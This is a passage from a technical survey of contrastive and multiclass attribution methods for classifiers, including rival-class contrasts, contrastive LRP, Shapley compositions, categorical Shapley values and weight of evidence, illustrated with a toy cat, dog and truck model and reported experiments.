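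Strongest-rival contrast can jump when two rivals are nearly tied. Suppose a photograph shows pointed ears and half-visible wheels, so "cat" and "truck" both have a logit of 2. If the wheels are slightly less visible, "cat" is the strongest rival and the ears get −1 for "dog", but if they are slightly more visible, "truck" is the strongest rival and the ears get +1. The weighted score stays near zero and changes smoothly. Korbit and Zanon prefer the weighted average for this reason.

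The weights $\alpha_s$ also define an effective number of competitors, $1/\sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s^2$. It is 1 when a single rival has all the remaining probability and $k$ when $k$ rivals share it equally. In the full photograph, it is 1.04 for "cat" and 1.65 for "truck". A value near 1 means that a comparison with the strongest rival alone would give almost the same result. A larger value means that the average covers several rivals, which may respond to a feature differently.

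The differences grow with the number of classes. Wang and Wang compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for a network that distinguishes 200 bird species. With mean contrast, each rival has a weight of only 1/199, and the heatmaps looked almost the same as those for the raw logit. With strongest-rival contrast, the heatmaps for the two leading species were exact negatives of each other, because each species was the other's strongest rival.

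Comparing only the two most probable classes leaves out the third. For one photograph, the network gave probabilities of 0.484 to the groove-billed ani, 0.251 to the fish crow and 0.182 to the shiny cowbird. The bird's head supported both the ani and the cowbird, but weighted contrast showed that it supported the cowbird more. Comparing the ani with the crow can't show this.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the class

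Interest in these contrasts grew out of a problem with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which can produce nearly the same heatmap for different classes. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied LRP to three image networks. For each photograph, they made one heatmap for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. All four were almost identical. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the explanations for "zebra" and "elephant" both highlighted both animals.

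Gu and colleagues trace this to how LRP sends a score backward through the network. Only neurons that were active for the image can receive the score, and the same neurons are active no matter which class LRP explains. The pattern of active neurons therefore largely determines the heatmap, and the choice of class has little effect.

Contrastive LRP is a form of mean contrast. It sends the target's score backward as usual, then spreads an equal score evenly over all the other classes and sends that backward too. Subtracting the second heatmap from the first cancels most of what they share. A variant reverses the signs of the target's final-layer weights instead of using the other classes. Both versions set negative results to zero, so they show only evidence for the target.

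To test the heatmaps, Gu and colleagues covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch at the highest-scored point and measured how far the correct class's activation fell. On AlexNet, the average fall was 0.162 for LRP and 0.209 and 0.203 for the two contrastive versions. The improvement was smaller on VGG16, where LRP scored 0.371 and the contrastive versions 0.384 and 0.391. Guided backpropagation, an older method that Gu and colleagues describe as insensitive to the class, did best on VGG16 with 0.448. A heatmap can evidently do well on this test by finding the main object, even if it isn't specific to the class.

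#### Weighting the rivals by probability

Equal weights can also assign credit to the wrong input. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give an example in which this happens because penalties from two rivals cancel all the relevance of a neuron that strongly supports the target. They replace the equal penalties with the softmax gradient, so the backward pass starts with $p_t(1-p_t)$ at the target and $-p_t p_s$ at each rival $s$. Dividing these values by $p_t(1-p_t)$ gives 1 and $-\alpha_s$, the weights that Wang and Wang later used.

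Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, this time measuring the fall in probability. For the correct class, their method did better than LRP and contrastive LRP. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, did slightly better than their method with patches of 5 by 5 pixels or larger.

They also explained the second most probable class, which is a better test because highlighting the main object no longer helps. On this test, their method did best at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind contrastive LRP. Covering the point that ordinary LRP scored highest made the second class *more* probable, which suggests that the point was on the leading class's object. Their method did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it. In one photograph, the penalties from other classes outweighed the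 evidence for the target, "chocolate sauce".

#### A test of class sensitivity

Grad-CAM and its relatives have a similar weakness. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared each image's heatmaps for its two most probable classes and counted how many of the top 5% of pixels the two heatmaps shared. They tested five existing methods on four network architectures and two photo datasets. For most methods, they could not establish that the typical overlap was below half.

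Low overlap alone does not make a heatmap good, since two random heatmaps would share only about 5% of their top pixels. Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed the highest-scored pixels and measured how much the network's confidence fell. Their method, CASE, had less overlap than the others and did about as well on this second test in most settings.

CASE averages the gradients of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It then removes from the target's gradient the component that points in the direction of this average. It uses the same comparison classes for every image of the target class, so it may miss an unusual competitor in a particular image.

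Removing a component is also different from subtracting the whole average, and it makes the result depend on the arbitrary shift of the logits. The toy model shows this with "cat" as the target and "dog" as its only rival:

| Ear weights for cat, dog and truck | Sharp focus | Fur | Pointed ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | −0.17 | −0.33 | +0.83 |
| 0, −1, −2 | +0.17 | +0.33 | +0.83 |

The two sets of weights give identical predictions, but the signs for sharp focus and fur differ between them. Subtracting the gradient of "dog" would give 0, 0 and 1 in both cases. CASE's lower overlap shows that its heatmaps vary with the class, but the signs within a heatmap need not have a fixed meaning.

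### Keeping only the positive or negative regions

In one of two tests of weighted contrast, Wang and Wang changed every pixel of 50,000 ImageNet photographs by a tiny amount, making it brighter or darker according to the sign of its score. Across nine networks, the weighted scores raised the target's probability and the networks' accuracy more than the logit gradient or the other two contrasts did. The logit gradient raised the logit, but without a matching rise in accuracy. The weighted scores' advantage was nearly guaranteed, because they have the same signs as the probability's gradient, and following those signs is the fastest way to raise the probability with small changes.

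The other experiment tests positive and negative regions separately. For each photograph, Wang and Wang kept the regions with positive scores for a class and blurred the rest, then did the same with the negative regions. They measured the class's probability as a share of the combined probability of the two leading classes. Keeping the positive regions should raise this share, and keeping the negative ones should lower it. They used only photographs in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1.

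Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*. They blurred equal areas for both kinds of heatmap so that neither could benefit from larger negative regions. The table gives both sets of results for Grad-CAM on the 200 bird species.

| Class explained | Whole image | Positive regions, logit map | Positive regions, weighted map | Negative regions, logit map | Negative regions, weighted map |
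|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading class, original study | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Leading class, reproduction | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, original study | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Second class, reproduction | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The rows for the second class are the most informative. In the reproduction, the positive regions of the logit map raised that class's share from 0.288 to 0.461, but the negative regions also raised it, to 0.402. Blurring removes evidence for both classes, which tends to bring their shares closer to one half and could explain much of both increases. It can't explain the weighted map's results, where the positive regions raised the share to 0.759 and the negative regions lowered it to 0.199.

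Wang and Wang found the same pattern on photographs of aircraft, food, flowers and cars. The weighted maps did better in every comparison, whether the removed regions were blurred or filled with black or an average colour.

The share compares only the two leading classes, however, so the experiment can't show whether including the other classes helps. For either of those two classes, strongest-rival contrast explains exactly this comparison, but neither study included it in the test.

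#### What the reproduction changed

Eriksson and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the procedure because the paper came without working code for the experiments. They found that the formula for limiting pixel changes had its minimum and maximum swapped, so it would not have kept pixels within the valid brightness range. It also had errors in the step numbering. The paper gives a maximum change of 0.001 per pixel, but Wang and Wang told them the limit was actually 0.003. With these corrections, the first experiment gave similar results. Strongest-rival contrast also raised probability and accuracy, while the logit gradient and mean contrast mainly raised the logit.

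Wang and Wang reported much larger positive than negative areas in ordinary heatmaps, but in the reproduction the negative areas were much larger. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two groups displayed the maps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe its display method. They also could not use the same photographs, because their network gave the second class too low a probability in them. The display does not affect the numerical results, but it may mislead a reader who judges a class by the size of its red and blue areas.

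Weighted contrast made little difference when one class dominated. In photographs where the second class had a probability below 0.1, the leading class averaged a probability of 0.985. Keeping the positive regions gave the leading class a share of 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted map. The weighted map did better only on the negative regions, where the share was 0.351, compared with 0.442 for the logit map. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the remaining probability is spread over many classes whose contributions cancel in the average. They also observed that classes with higher logits tend to have larger gradients, so the leading class's own map outweighs the part subtracted from it.

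The approach worked with some other methods but not all. With XGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, the positive regions raised the second class's share from 0.288 to 0.504 with the logit map and to 0.785 with the weighted map. A modified version of FullGrad, which adds up gradients from all layers, produced entirely negative maps. Eriksson and colleagues rescaled these maps so that they had both positive and negative areas, but after rescaling, a positive score only means that a region ranks above the others. For a vision transformer, Grad-CAM mostly produced heatmaps unrelated to the image, with or without contrast. A method based on the transformer's attention layers did better.

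They also point out that all the measurements use probabilities, so it is unsurprising that explanations of probabilities score best. They suggest that the paper's greatest contribution may be its heatmaps, which show clearly which areas of an image matter for a particular class. Others had already computed heatmaps from the softmax output, but Wang and Wang proved what such heatmaps explain.

### A changing mixture of rivals

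The experiments leave open whether "all the other classes" is a sensible thing to compare a class with. The toy model's logits are sums of separate contributions from each feature, but its one-versus-rest log-odds are not. For the full photograph and an all-absent baseline, their Shapley values are as follows:

| Feature | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp focus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | +0.470 | +0.382 | −3.000 |
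| Pointed ears | +1.205 | −0.696 | −1.620 |
| Total | +1.675 | −0.314 | −4.620 |

The value of 1.205 for pointed ears is the average of two effects. Adding the ears to an empty picture raises the log-odds of "cat" by 1.380, but adding them after fur raises the log-odds by only 1.030. The ears change each logit by the same amount in both cases, but the relative probabilities of the other classes differ. "Dog" and "truck" are equally probable in the empty picture. Once fur is present, "dog" has 95% of the probability not assigned to "cat", and the ears raise the logit of "dog" too, so the log-odds of "cat" rise less. For "truck", the ears' effect is −1.620 in either order, because fur raises the logits of "cat" and "dog" equally and so doesn't change their probabilities relative to each other.

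Unlike attributions to probabilities, one-versus-rest attributions do not have to sum to zero over the classes. Those for pointed ears sum to −1.111. No single change can raise every class's log-odds, because their probabilities can't all rise, but an average over several changes can be positive for every class. Suppose that in another model, one in which features interact, adding a feature has these effects:

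| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability when the feature comes first | 0.0001 → 0.10 | 0.49995 → 0.45 | 0.49995 → 0.45 |
| Probability when the feature comes second | 0.98 → 0.80 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.01 → 0.10 |
| Shapley value for the probability | −0.040 | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| Shapley value for the one-versus-rest log-odds | +2.25 | +1.10 | +1.10 |

The log-odds give great weight to changes in probability that start near zero, and each class has one such change. Reading the last row as evidence for all three classes would misrepresent what happens in either order.

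Subtracting one-versus-rest attributions also doesn't recover a pairwise explanation. In the toy model, subtracting the "dog" column from the "cat" column gives 0.088 for fur and 1.901 for pointed ears, but the correct pairwise values for "cat" over "dog" are 0 and 1. The two columns use different mixtures of rival classes, since "cat" and "dog" are each among the other's rivals.

### Duplicate classes

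The list of classes affects the mixture too. Suppose the toy model gains a second "dog" class with the same weights as the first. Nothing has changed in how fur affects any logit, but some of fur's scores for "cat" fall:

| Score of fur for "cat" | One "dog" class | Two identical "dog" classes |
|---|---|---|
| One-versus-rest Shapley value | 0.470 | 0.270 |
| Centred contribution | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pairwise, cat over dog | 0 | 0 |
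| Pairwise, cat over truck | 3 | 3 |

This looks like a defect, because someone could add near-copies of a class's rivals to weaken the apparent evidence for that class in every score except the pairwise ones.

The one-versus-rest score can be defended on the grounds that the second "dog" class takes probability from "cat", which falls from 0.727 to 0.574 in the full photograph. Furry animals now account for more of the probability assigned to the other classes, so fur does less to distinguish a cat from them. Adding fur to a photograph with sharp focus and pointed ears raises the probability of "cat" from 0.665 to 0.727 with one "dog" class, but only from 0.534 to 0.574 with two. A score that stayed at 0.470 would not reflect this difference.

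The defence is weaker for centring. Suppose that instead of adding a class, the model splits the probability of "dog" equally between "spaniel" and "terrier". Each breed's logit is then the old "dog" logit minus $\ln 2$, so their exponentials add up to the old value. The probability of "cat" and its one-versus-rest attributions don't change for any photograph, so fur keeps its 0.470. But fur's centred contribution still drops to 0.75, because centring gives every class equal weight, regardless of its probability.

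### Adding up absolute values

One-versus-rest attributions give each feature as many numbers as there are classes, and it is tempting to reduce them to one. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, do this for a simple probabilistic model. Naive Bayes estimates how often each feature value occurs in each class, then multiplies these frequencies as if the features were independent within a class. With two classes, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, the log-odds are a sum over the features, which gives an exact formula for the Shapley value of feature $i$:

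$$\phi_i = w_i\left(\ln\frac{P(x_i \mid Y_1)}{P(x_i \mid Y_0)} - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(X_i \mid Y_1)}{P(X_i \mid Y_0)}\right]\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight the model gives the feature, and the expectation is the average over the population.

With more than two classes, Lemaire and colleagues take each class in turn as $Y_1$ and all the others together as $Y_0$. They then sum the absolute values of the results to find the features with the greatest overall impact. In the toy model, this would give 3.85 for fur and 3.52 for pointed ears. The totals are similar, but fur mainly separates animals from trucks, while pointed ears are evidence for "cat" over both other classes.

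In *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, Lemaire and Clérot (2026) now advise against summing a feature's absolute contributions across classes, because the sum discards the direction of the evidence for each class. For example, if half of the photographs in a population show pointed ears, the feature's centred contributions to "cat", "dog" and "truck" could be +0.5, 0 and −0.5 when the ears are present, and −0.5, 0 and +0.5 when they are missing. The absolute values add up to 1 in both cases, although the evidence points in opposite directions.

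They ask how to measure whether a classifier treats two cases alike, and they recommend comparing the cases feature by feature and class by class. In a test on twelve datasets, they used this measure to find each case's nearest neighbour and predicted the case's class from it. The average accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 82.3% and 82.6% for two older measures, but the differences were not statistically significant. The test did not include the sum of absolute values, so the objection to that measure depends on the argument about direction.

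Lemaire and Clérot note that their formula needs the extra assumption that the features are independent within "the rest". A mixture of classes seldom meets this assumption, even if each class does. Suppose that fur and pointed ears each occur in 90% of cats, 90% of dogs and 10% of trucks, independently within each class, and that the classes are equally common. Among the dogs and trucks together, fur and pointed ears tend to occur together, because both are common in dogs and rare in trucks.

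For a photograph with both features, naive Bayes gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.497 each. The additive formula compares each feature's 90% among cats with its 50% among the rest, so it adds $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588$ for each feature. The resulting log-odds give "cat" a probability of 0.618, so the scores add up to the output of a different classifier from naive Bayes.

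## Explaining the whole set of classes together

One-versus-rest explanations compare each class with a different mixture of the other classes, so they do not combine to explain the whole prediction. In the toy model, every class starts with a probability of 1/3. Adding the one-versus-rest Shapley values of pointed ears to each class's log-odds gives probabilities of 0.625 for "cat", 0.200 for "dog" and 0.090 for "truck", which sum to 0.915 instead of 1. Noé and colleagues raise this objection and propose a method that explains the probabilities as one distribution. Other methods measure how often a feature changes the chosen class, or split a choice among many classes into smaller choices.

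### Shapley compositions

In some kinds of data, such as the proportions of chemicals in a sample, only the ratios between the parts carry information. The statistician John Aitchison developed a geometry for such data, and Noé and colleagues apply it to class probabilities. To add two distributions $p$ and $q$, one multiplies them class by class and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

$$p \oplus q = \frac{(p_1 q_1, \dots, p_K q_K)}{\sum_{k} p_k q_k}$$

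Subtraction divides the probabilities instead of multiplying them, and scaling by a number raises each probability to that power. The uniform distribution acts as zero, because adding it changes nothing. Bayes' rule combines prior probabilities with new evidence by the same addition.

A Shapley composition is a Shapley value computed with these operations. For every order of the features, the method subtracts the distribution without the feature from the distribution with it, then averages the results. Each feature's contribution is itself a distribution, which describes a movement of the whole prediction. For the photograph with all three features and a baseline with none, the contributions are as follows:

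| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of sharp focus | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Contribution of fur | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 |
| Contribution of pointed ears | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Sum, using $\oplus$ | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |

The last row is the model's prediction. Sharp focus contributes the uniform distribution, which means that it moves nothing.

#### The link to centred contributions

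The numbers are easier to read as centred log-ratios. For each class, one takes the logarithm of the probability and subtracts the mean logarithm over all classes. In a softmax model, the denominator cancels:

$$\ln p_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} \ln p_j = z_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} z_j$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in $\oplus$ into addition, so a feature's Shapley composition, written in logarithms, is the ordinary Shapley value of the centred logit. By linearity, this is the feature's centred contribution. If the logits are sums of separate contributions from each feature, as in the toy model, the result is the same whatever order the features are added in. The composition for pointed ears becomes 1, 0 and −1, and the one for fur becomes 1, 1 and −2.

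Shapley compositions therefore contain the same information as centred Shapley values for logits. Noé and colleagues add a geometric way to read them. The length of a contribution measures its overall strength and equals the square root of the sum of the squared centred contributions. The contribution of pointed ears has a length of 1.41, and that of fur 2.45. The angle between two contributions shows whether the features push the prediction in similar directions. For plotting, Noé and colleagues use a different set of log-ratios, with $K-1$ perpendicular axes, but lengths and angles stay the same.

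#### Which properties make the rule unique

Noé and colleagues state that the Shapley composition is the only rule with three of the usual Shapley properties (linearity, symmetry and efficiency) when Aitchison's operations replace ordinary addition and scaling. Efficiency then means that the contributions add up to the change from the baseline distribution to the prediction.

These three properties alone do not make the Shapley composition unique. A rule that divides the total movement equally among all the features also satisfies them, although it would credit sharp focus with a third of the movement. The published proof of uniqueness also assumes a fourth property, the dummy property, which is that a feature with no effect contributes nothing.

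#### An iris flower

The paper's main example uses the well-known iris flower dataset. A classifier uses the length and width of a flower's petals and sepals to choose among three species, setosa, versicolor and virginica. For one versicolor flower, the contributions have magnitudes of 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length. The two petal measurements move the prediction in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99 between their contributions.

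To find out which species a feature supports, Noé and colleagues measure how far its contribution points toward each class and equally away from the others. This measure is the centred contribution times $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$, so the two have the same sign. Because it is only about 0.01 for petal length and virginica, they conclude that petal length does not affect the probability of virginica. This does not follow, because a feature with a centred contribution of zero can still change the class's probability, as pointed ears do for "dog".

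With three classes, a two-dimensional plot shows the contributions as arrows leading from the baseline to the prediction. Four classes need a three-dimensional plot. For ten handwritten digits, Noé and colleagues plot two comparisons at a time, such as 0 against 6, and 1 against 7 and 8 together, or draw a bar chart of all ten classes for each feature.

#### Zero probabilities and unlikely classes

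Aitchison's geometry requires every probability to be positive, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, apart from rounding, but a decision tree can. If a tiny number replaces the zero, the result depends on that number. Suppose a feature changes the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "truck" from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If 0.001 replaces the zero, the feature's centred contribution to "dog" is +1.63. With 0.000001 it is +3.93, although the probability of "dog" did not change. No replacement value is neutral, so the requirement for positive probabilities is a problem for classifiers that output zeros.

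Another concern is that very unlikely classes count as much as likely ones, as in centring. In the toy model, fur therefore has the longer contribution, even though only pointed ears help separate the two likely classes, "cat" and "dog".

The effect can be extreme when there are many classes. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, and one feature raises the "cat" logit by 1 and lowers the "dog" logit by 1. A second feature leaves these two logits unchanged, raises half of the remaining 998 by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. The first feature's contribution has a length of 1.41 and the second's has a length of 3.16, even if "cat" and "dog" share nearly all the probability.

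Equal weighting suits some purposes. For example, a doctor may care about evidence for a rare but dangerous disease even when its probability stays low. When only the leading classes matter, one can drop the others and rescale the remaining probabilities, which keeps their ratios unchanged. Without "truck", fur contributes nothing, and the ears contribute +0.5 to "cat" and −0.5 to "dog". The length of a contribution is a good measure of importance only if the list of classes suits the question.

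### Categorical Shapley values

Users may find changes in the decision easier to think about than ratios of probabilities. In *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) treat the classifier's output as a random draw from the class probabilities. They then ask how likely adding a feature is to flip the draw from one class to another. A categorical Shapley value lists these flip probabilities for every pair of classes, averaged over the orders in which the features could be added.

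#### The shared random draw

How often the drawn class changes when a feature is removed depends on the class probabilities with and without the feature, and on how the two draws are related. If the draws were independent, even sharp focus would seem to matter, because two independent draws from the toy model's final probabilities differ 40% of the time.

Franceschi and colleagues therefore use the same random numbers for both draws. They add a random number to each logit and pick the class with the largest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, the probability of picking each class is exactly its softmax probability. Because the random numbers stay the same when the feature is added, the pick can flip from class $s$ to class $r$ only if the feature raises the logit of $r$ by more than the logit of $s$, so a feature that raises all logits equally never causes a flip.

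For the full photograph and an all-absent baseline, the flip probabilities are as follows:

| Feature | Dog to cat | Truck to cat | Truck to dog | Any flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp focus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 0 | 0.108 | 0.089 | 0.197 |
| Pointed ears | 0.172 | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.303 |

Franceschi and colleagues prove that a feature's flips into a class minus its flips out of that class equal the feature's ordinary Shapley value for the class's probability. For "dog" and pointed ears, this gives 0.018 − 0.172 = −0.154, as before. The ordinary value shows only that "dog" lost probability, while the flips also show that most of what "cat" gained came from "dog".

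The flips also reveal effects that cancel in an average. Suppose an output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is present. Whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0, so both have a Shapley value of zero. Under the method of Franceschi and colleagues, each input changes the output with probability 1, upward half the time and downward half the time.

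#### What a flip does not mean

Most classifiers report the most probable class rather than drawing one at random, so a flip probability is not the probability that the reported class changes. For example, adding fur to a photograph with sharp focus and pointed ears leaves "cat" as the most probable class, but the flip probability is 0.085.

The result also depends on how the random numbers enter. Franceschi and colleagues say that any process giving the right class probabilities leads to the same flips, but this is not true in general. Another valid process draws one number between 0 and 1 and assigns each class an interval as long as its probability. Suppose the intervals run in the order "cat", "dog", "truck", and pointed ears join a photograph with sharp focus and fur:

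| Process | Dog to cat | Truck to cat | Truck to dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel numbers | 0.222 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| One number, three intervals | 0.240 | 0 | 0.019 |

Both processes give the same probabilities before and after, so each class's net gain or loss is the same under both. They differ in which class the probability came from. The Gumbel process has the advantage of not depending on the order of the classes, but the classifier's probabilities do not determine which process to use.

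Flip probabilities do not add up over the features either; only the net flows do. In the toy model, the flip probabilities for fur and pointed ears sum to 0.500, but the probability of a flip when going directly from the baseline to the full photograph is 0.450. A draw that goes from "truck" to "dog" and then to "cat" counts as two flips in the sum but only one in the direct comparison.

#### Digits, photographs and X-rays

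Franceschi and colleagues applied the method to an image of the digit 8, treating each pixel as a feature. The method replaces the ordinary Shapley heatmap for "8" with 18 maps, nine for flips into "8" and nine for flips out of it. One map shows the pixels that distinguish the 8 from a 2, and another shows pixels that move some probability from "8" to "5".

To test the maps, they blacked out pixels in order of their flip probability from a rival class to the predicted one. This lowered the predicted class's probability and raised the rival's. Blacking out pixels in the order given by either class's ordinary Shapley values generally changed the probabilities more slowly, or changed only one of them. The test covered the digit and one photograph of a computer. It did not include the most obvious comparison, the difference between the two classes' Shapley values, so it does not show that flip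 probabilities are better than a simple pairwise explanation.

Franceschi and colleagues explained a photograph classifier with 1,000 possible classes by keeping the 25 most probable classes and merging the rest into "other". In a photograph that the network labelled "Egyptian cat", the ears and tail shifted probability from "fox squirrel" to "Egyptian cat", and a paw shifted probability from "plastic bag" to "Egyptian cat".

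They also used flips to study gender stereotypes in language models. When they changed "He" to "She" in "He works as a" or a rephrased version, the small model GPT-2 flipped from "pilot" to "nurse" with a probability of 0.29. The largest flip in the bigger GPT2-XL was from "lawyer" to "nurse", at 0.07. These numbers depend on the list of about 100 continuations they allowed.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Explaining Multiclass Classifiers with Categorical Values* (2023), applied the method to chest X-rays in three scenarios that involved detecting pneumonia and identifying its subtype. Flips suit this task because one part of an X-ray may move the prediction from "healthy" to a type of pneumonia, while another may only move it between types. An ordinary attribution for one subtype would combine these two effects.

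### Weight of evidence

Compositions and flips both describe how a model's output changes. The weight of evidence instead asks how well each class predicts the features. Its best-known advocate was the statistician I. J. Good, and Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted it to classifiers with many classes. For evidence $e$ and two competing hypotheses $h$ and $h'$, the weight of evidence is

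$$W = \ln\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid h')}$$

The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely under $h$, negative if it is more likely under $h'$, and zero if it is equally likely under both. For example, if fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it, fever has a weight of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, in favour of flu.

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the weight of evidence:

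$$\ln\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(h' \mid e)} = \ln\frac{P(h)}{P(h')} + W$$

This separates the evidence from the features from how common each class was to begin with. According to Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, Good showed that three requirements determine the formula up to a constant factor. The measure must depend only on how likely the evidence is under $h$ and under its opposite. The measure and the prior probability of $h$ must together determine the probability of $h$ given the evidence. The weights of separate pieces of evidence must also add up.

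#### Adding up dependent evidence

The weights of several features add up exactly to their combined weight if each one is calculated given the features before it. In the naive Bayes example, where fur and pointed ears were equally common within each class, fur has a weight of 0.588 for "cat" against the other two classes together. Among the furry members of those two classes, 82% have pointed ears, compared with 90% of furry cats, so the ears add only $\ln(0.9/0.82) = 0.093$. Giving both features 0.588 would count the evidence they share twice. But reversing the order swaps the two weights, although the features play identical roles. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest choosing the order at random or sorting the features by weight. A Shapley value would average each feature's weight over all the orders.

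#### A sequence of smaller contrasts

Comparing one disease with 100,000 others seldom gives a useful explanation. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore rule out classes in stages. A medical explanation might first show why the symptoms point to a viral disease rather than a bacterial one, and then why they point to flu rather than another viral disease.

A similar sequence for the toy classes might first rule out "truck" and then decide between "cat" and "dog". Suppose the three classes are equally common and sharp focus is equally frequent in all of them. Fur occurs in 90% of cats, 90% of dogs and 10% of trucks. Pointed ears occur in 80% of cats, 40% of dogs and 10% of trucks. The features are independent within each class.

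| | "Cat or dog" against "truck" | "Cat" against "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds before the evidence | 0.69 | 0 |
| Weight of sharp focus | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of fur | 2.20 | 0 |
| Weight of pointed ears | 1.79 | 0.69 |
| Log-odds after the evidence | 4.68 | 0.69 |

The probability that the photograph shows an animal is 0.991, and if it does, the probability that the animal is a cat is 0.667. Multiplying the two gives "cat" a probability of 0.661. Separating the two steps makes clear that fur settles whether the photograph shows an animal but has no bearing on whether the animal is a cat.

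The choice of grouping can reverse the sign of a feature's weight. If the first step compares "cat or truck" with "dog", fur has a weight of −0.59, because half of the cats and trucks have fur, compared with 90% of the dogs. In the second step, fur counts toward "cat" and against "truck". Both sequences lead to the same final probability, but only the one that groups the animals is easy to understand. Because a group is a mixture of classes, its weights also depend on how common each class is, as they do for "all the others".

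If no natural grouping exists, the method searches for a grouping. At each step, it looks for a group that contains the predicted class, has strong evidence in its favour, and includes about half of the remaining classes. With 1,000 classes, this takes about ten steps.

#### Estimating the likelihoods

Few classifiers calculate how likely the features are for each class. For the others, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a separate model of these likelihoods to the classifier's predictions, and the explanation is only as good as that model. In their tests with artificial data, the estimated weights became more accurate with more samples and less accurate with more features. The tests used a naive Bayes classifier and a likelihood model of the same kind, so they do not show how large the error is when the two models make different assumptions. Likelihoods are especially hard to estimate for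 images.

#### A study with ten practitioners

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested the method with ten people who worked in machine learning. The participants used it to explain a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories using 59 features. They first completed a tutorial designed to take about 40 minutes, and the whole study took 1.7 hours on average.

Seven of the ten participants had trouble with the classes' prior probabilities, and the participants spent a third of their tutorial time on them. Most eventually ignored these probabilities or used them incorrectly. Some also confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. Seven participants answered accurately in the part of the study that required stepwise explanations, such as why the model had ruled out certain categories. One called the steps a "story of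 how the prediction was made".

The study shows that experienced users can work with stepwise explanations after some training. But it had no comparison group, and the researchers wrote questions that can be answered precisely only with stepwise explanations, so it does not show that users do better with these than with other explanations that cover all the classes. Some participants did not expect to use the tool in their own work.

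#### Measuring stability

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, use the same formula to test the hypothesis that a particular set of features is the relevant one. They run an attribution method many times on the same input. The weight of evidence for the set is high if most runs select exactly that set, and infinite if all of them do.

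They compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on randomly altered copies of the input. For each of 50 inputs per dataset, the hypothesis was the set of features that ranked highest on average. The table gives the number of inputs for which every run selected that set.

| Method | Diabetes | Heart disease | Mobile phones | Customer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
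| LIME | 5 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| SHAP | 50 | 25 | 41 | 50 |

SHAP was much more consistent, but a method can make the same mistake in every run. Conti and colleagues ignore the signs when they select the features, so a feature could switch from favouring a class to opposing it without affecting the result. They also do not test whether small changes in the input or the likelihood model change the groups of classes in the stepwise explanations of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues.

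### Contrastive whole-output explanation

Stepwise explanations need likelihoods, which are hard to estimate for images. In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to heatmaps. In one of their examples, the network GoogLeNet classified a photograph of a screwdriver as "screwdriver" with probability 0.49 and "syringe" with probability 0.38. Ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two classes were almost identical. When they contrasted the classes, the "screwdriver" map highlighted the handle and the "syringe" map highlighted the shaft.

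#### Grouping classes that the network confuses

The task is harder when a photograph contains several objects. For one picture of musical instruments, the network ResNet-50 gave "cello" a probability of 0.839, "acoustic guitar" 0.081, "banjo" 0.036, "violin" 0.021 and "electric guitar" 0.008. "Cello" and "violin" are competing labels for one instrument, and the other three are competing labels for another. Contrasting "cello" with all four rivals at once would mix the question of where the object is with the question of what it is.

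Xie and colleagues separate these questions as follows:

1. Before explaining anything, run the network on many images and list its most probable classes for each one. Group the classes that often appear in the same list.
2. For the image at hand, take the leading classes and divide them into these groups.
3. Make a heatmap for each group that contrasts it with the other groups.
4. Within each group, make a heatmap for each class that contrasts it with the other classes in the group, using only the regions that supported the group.

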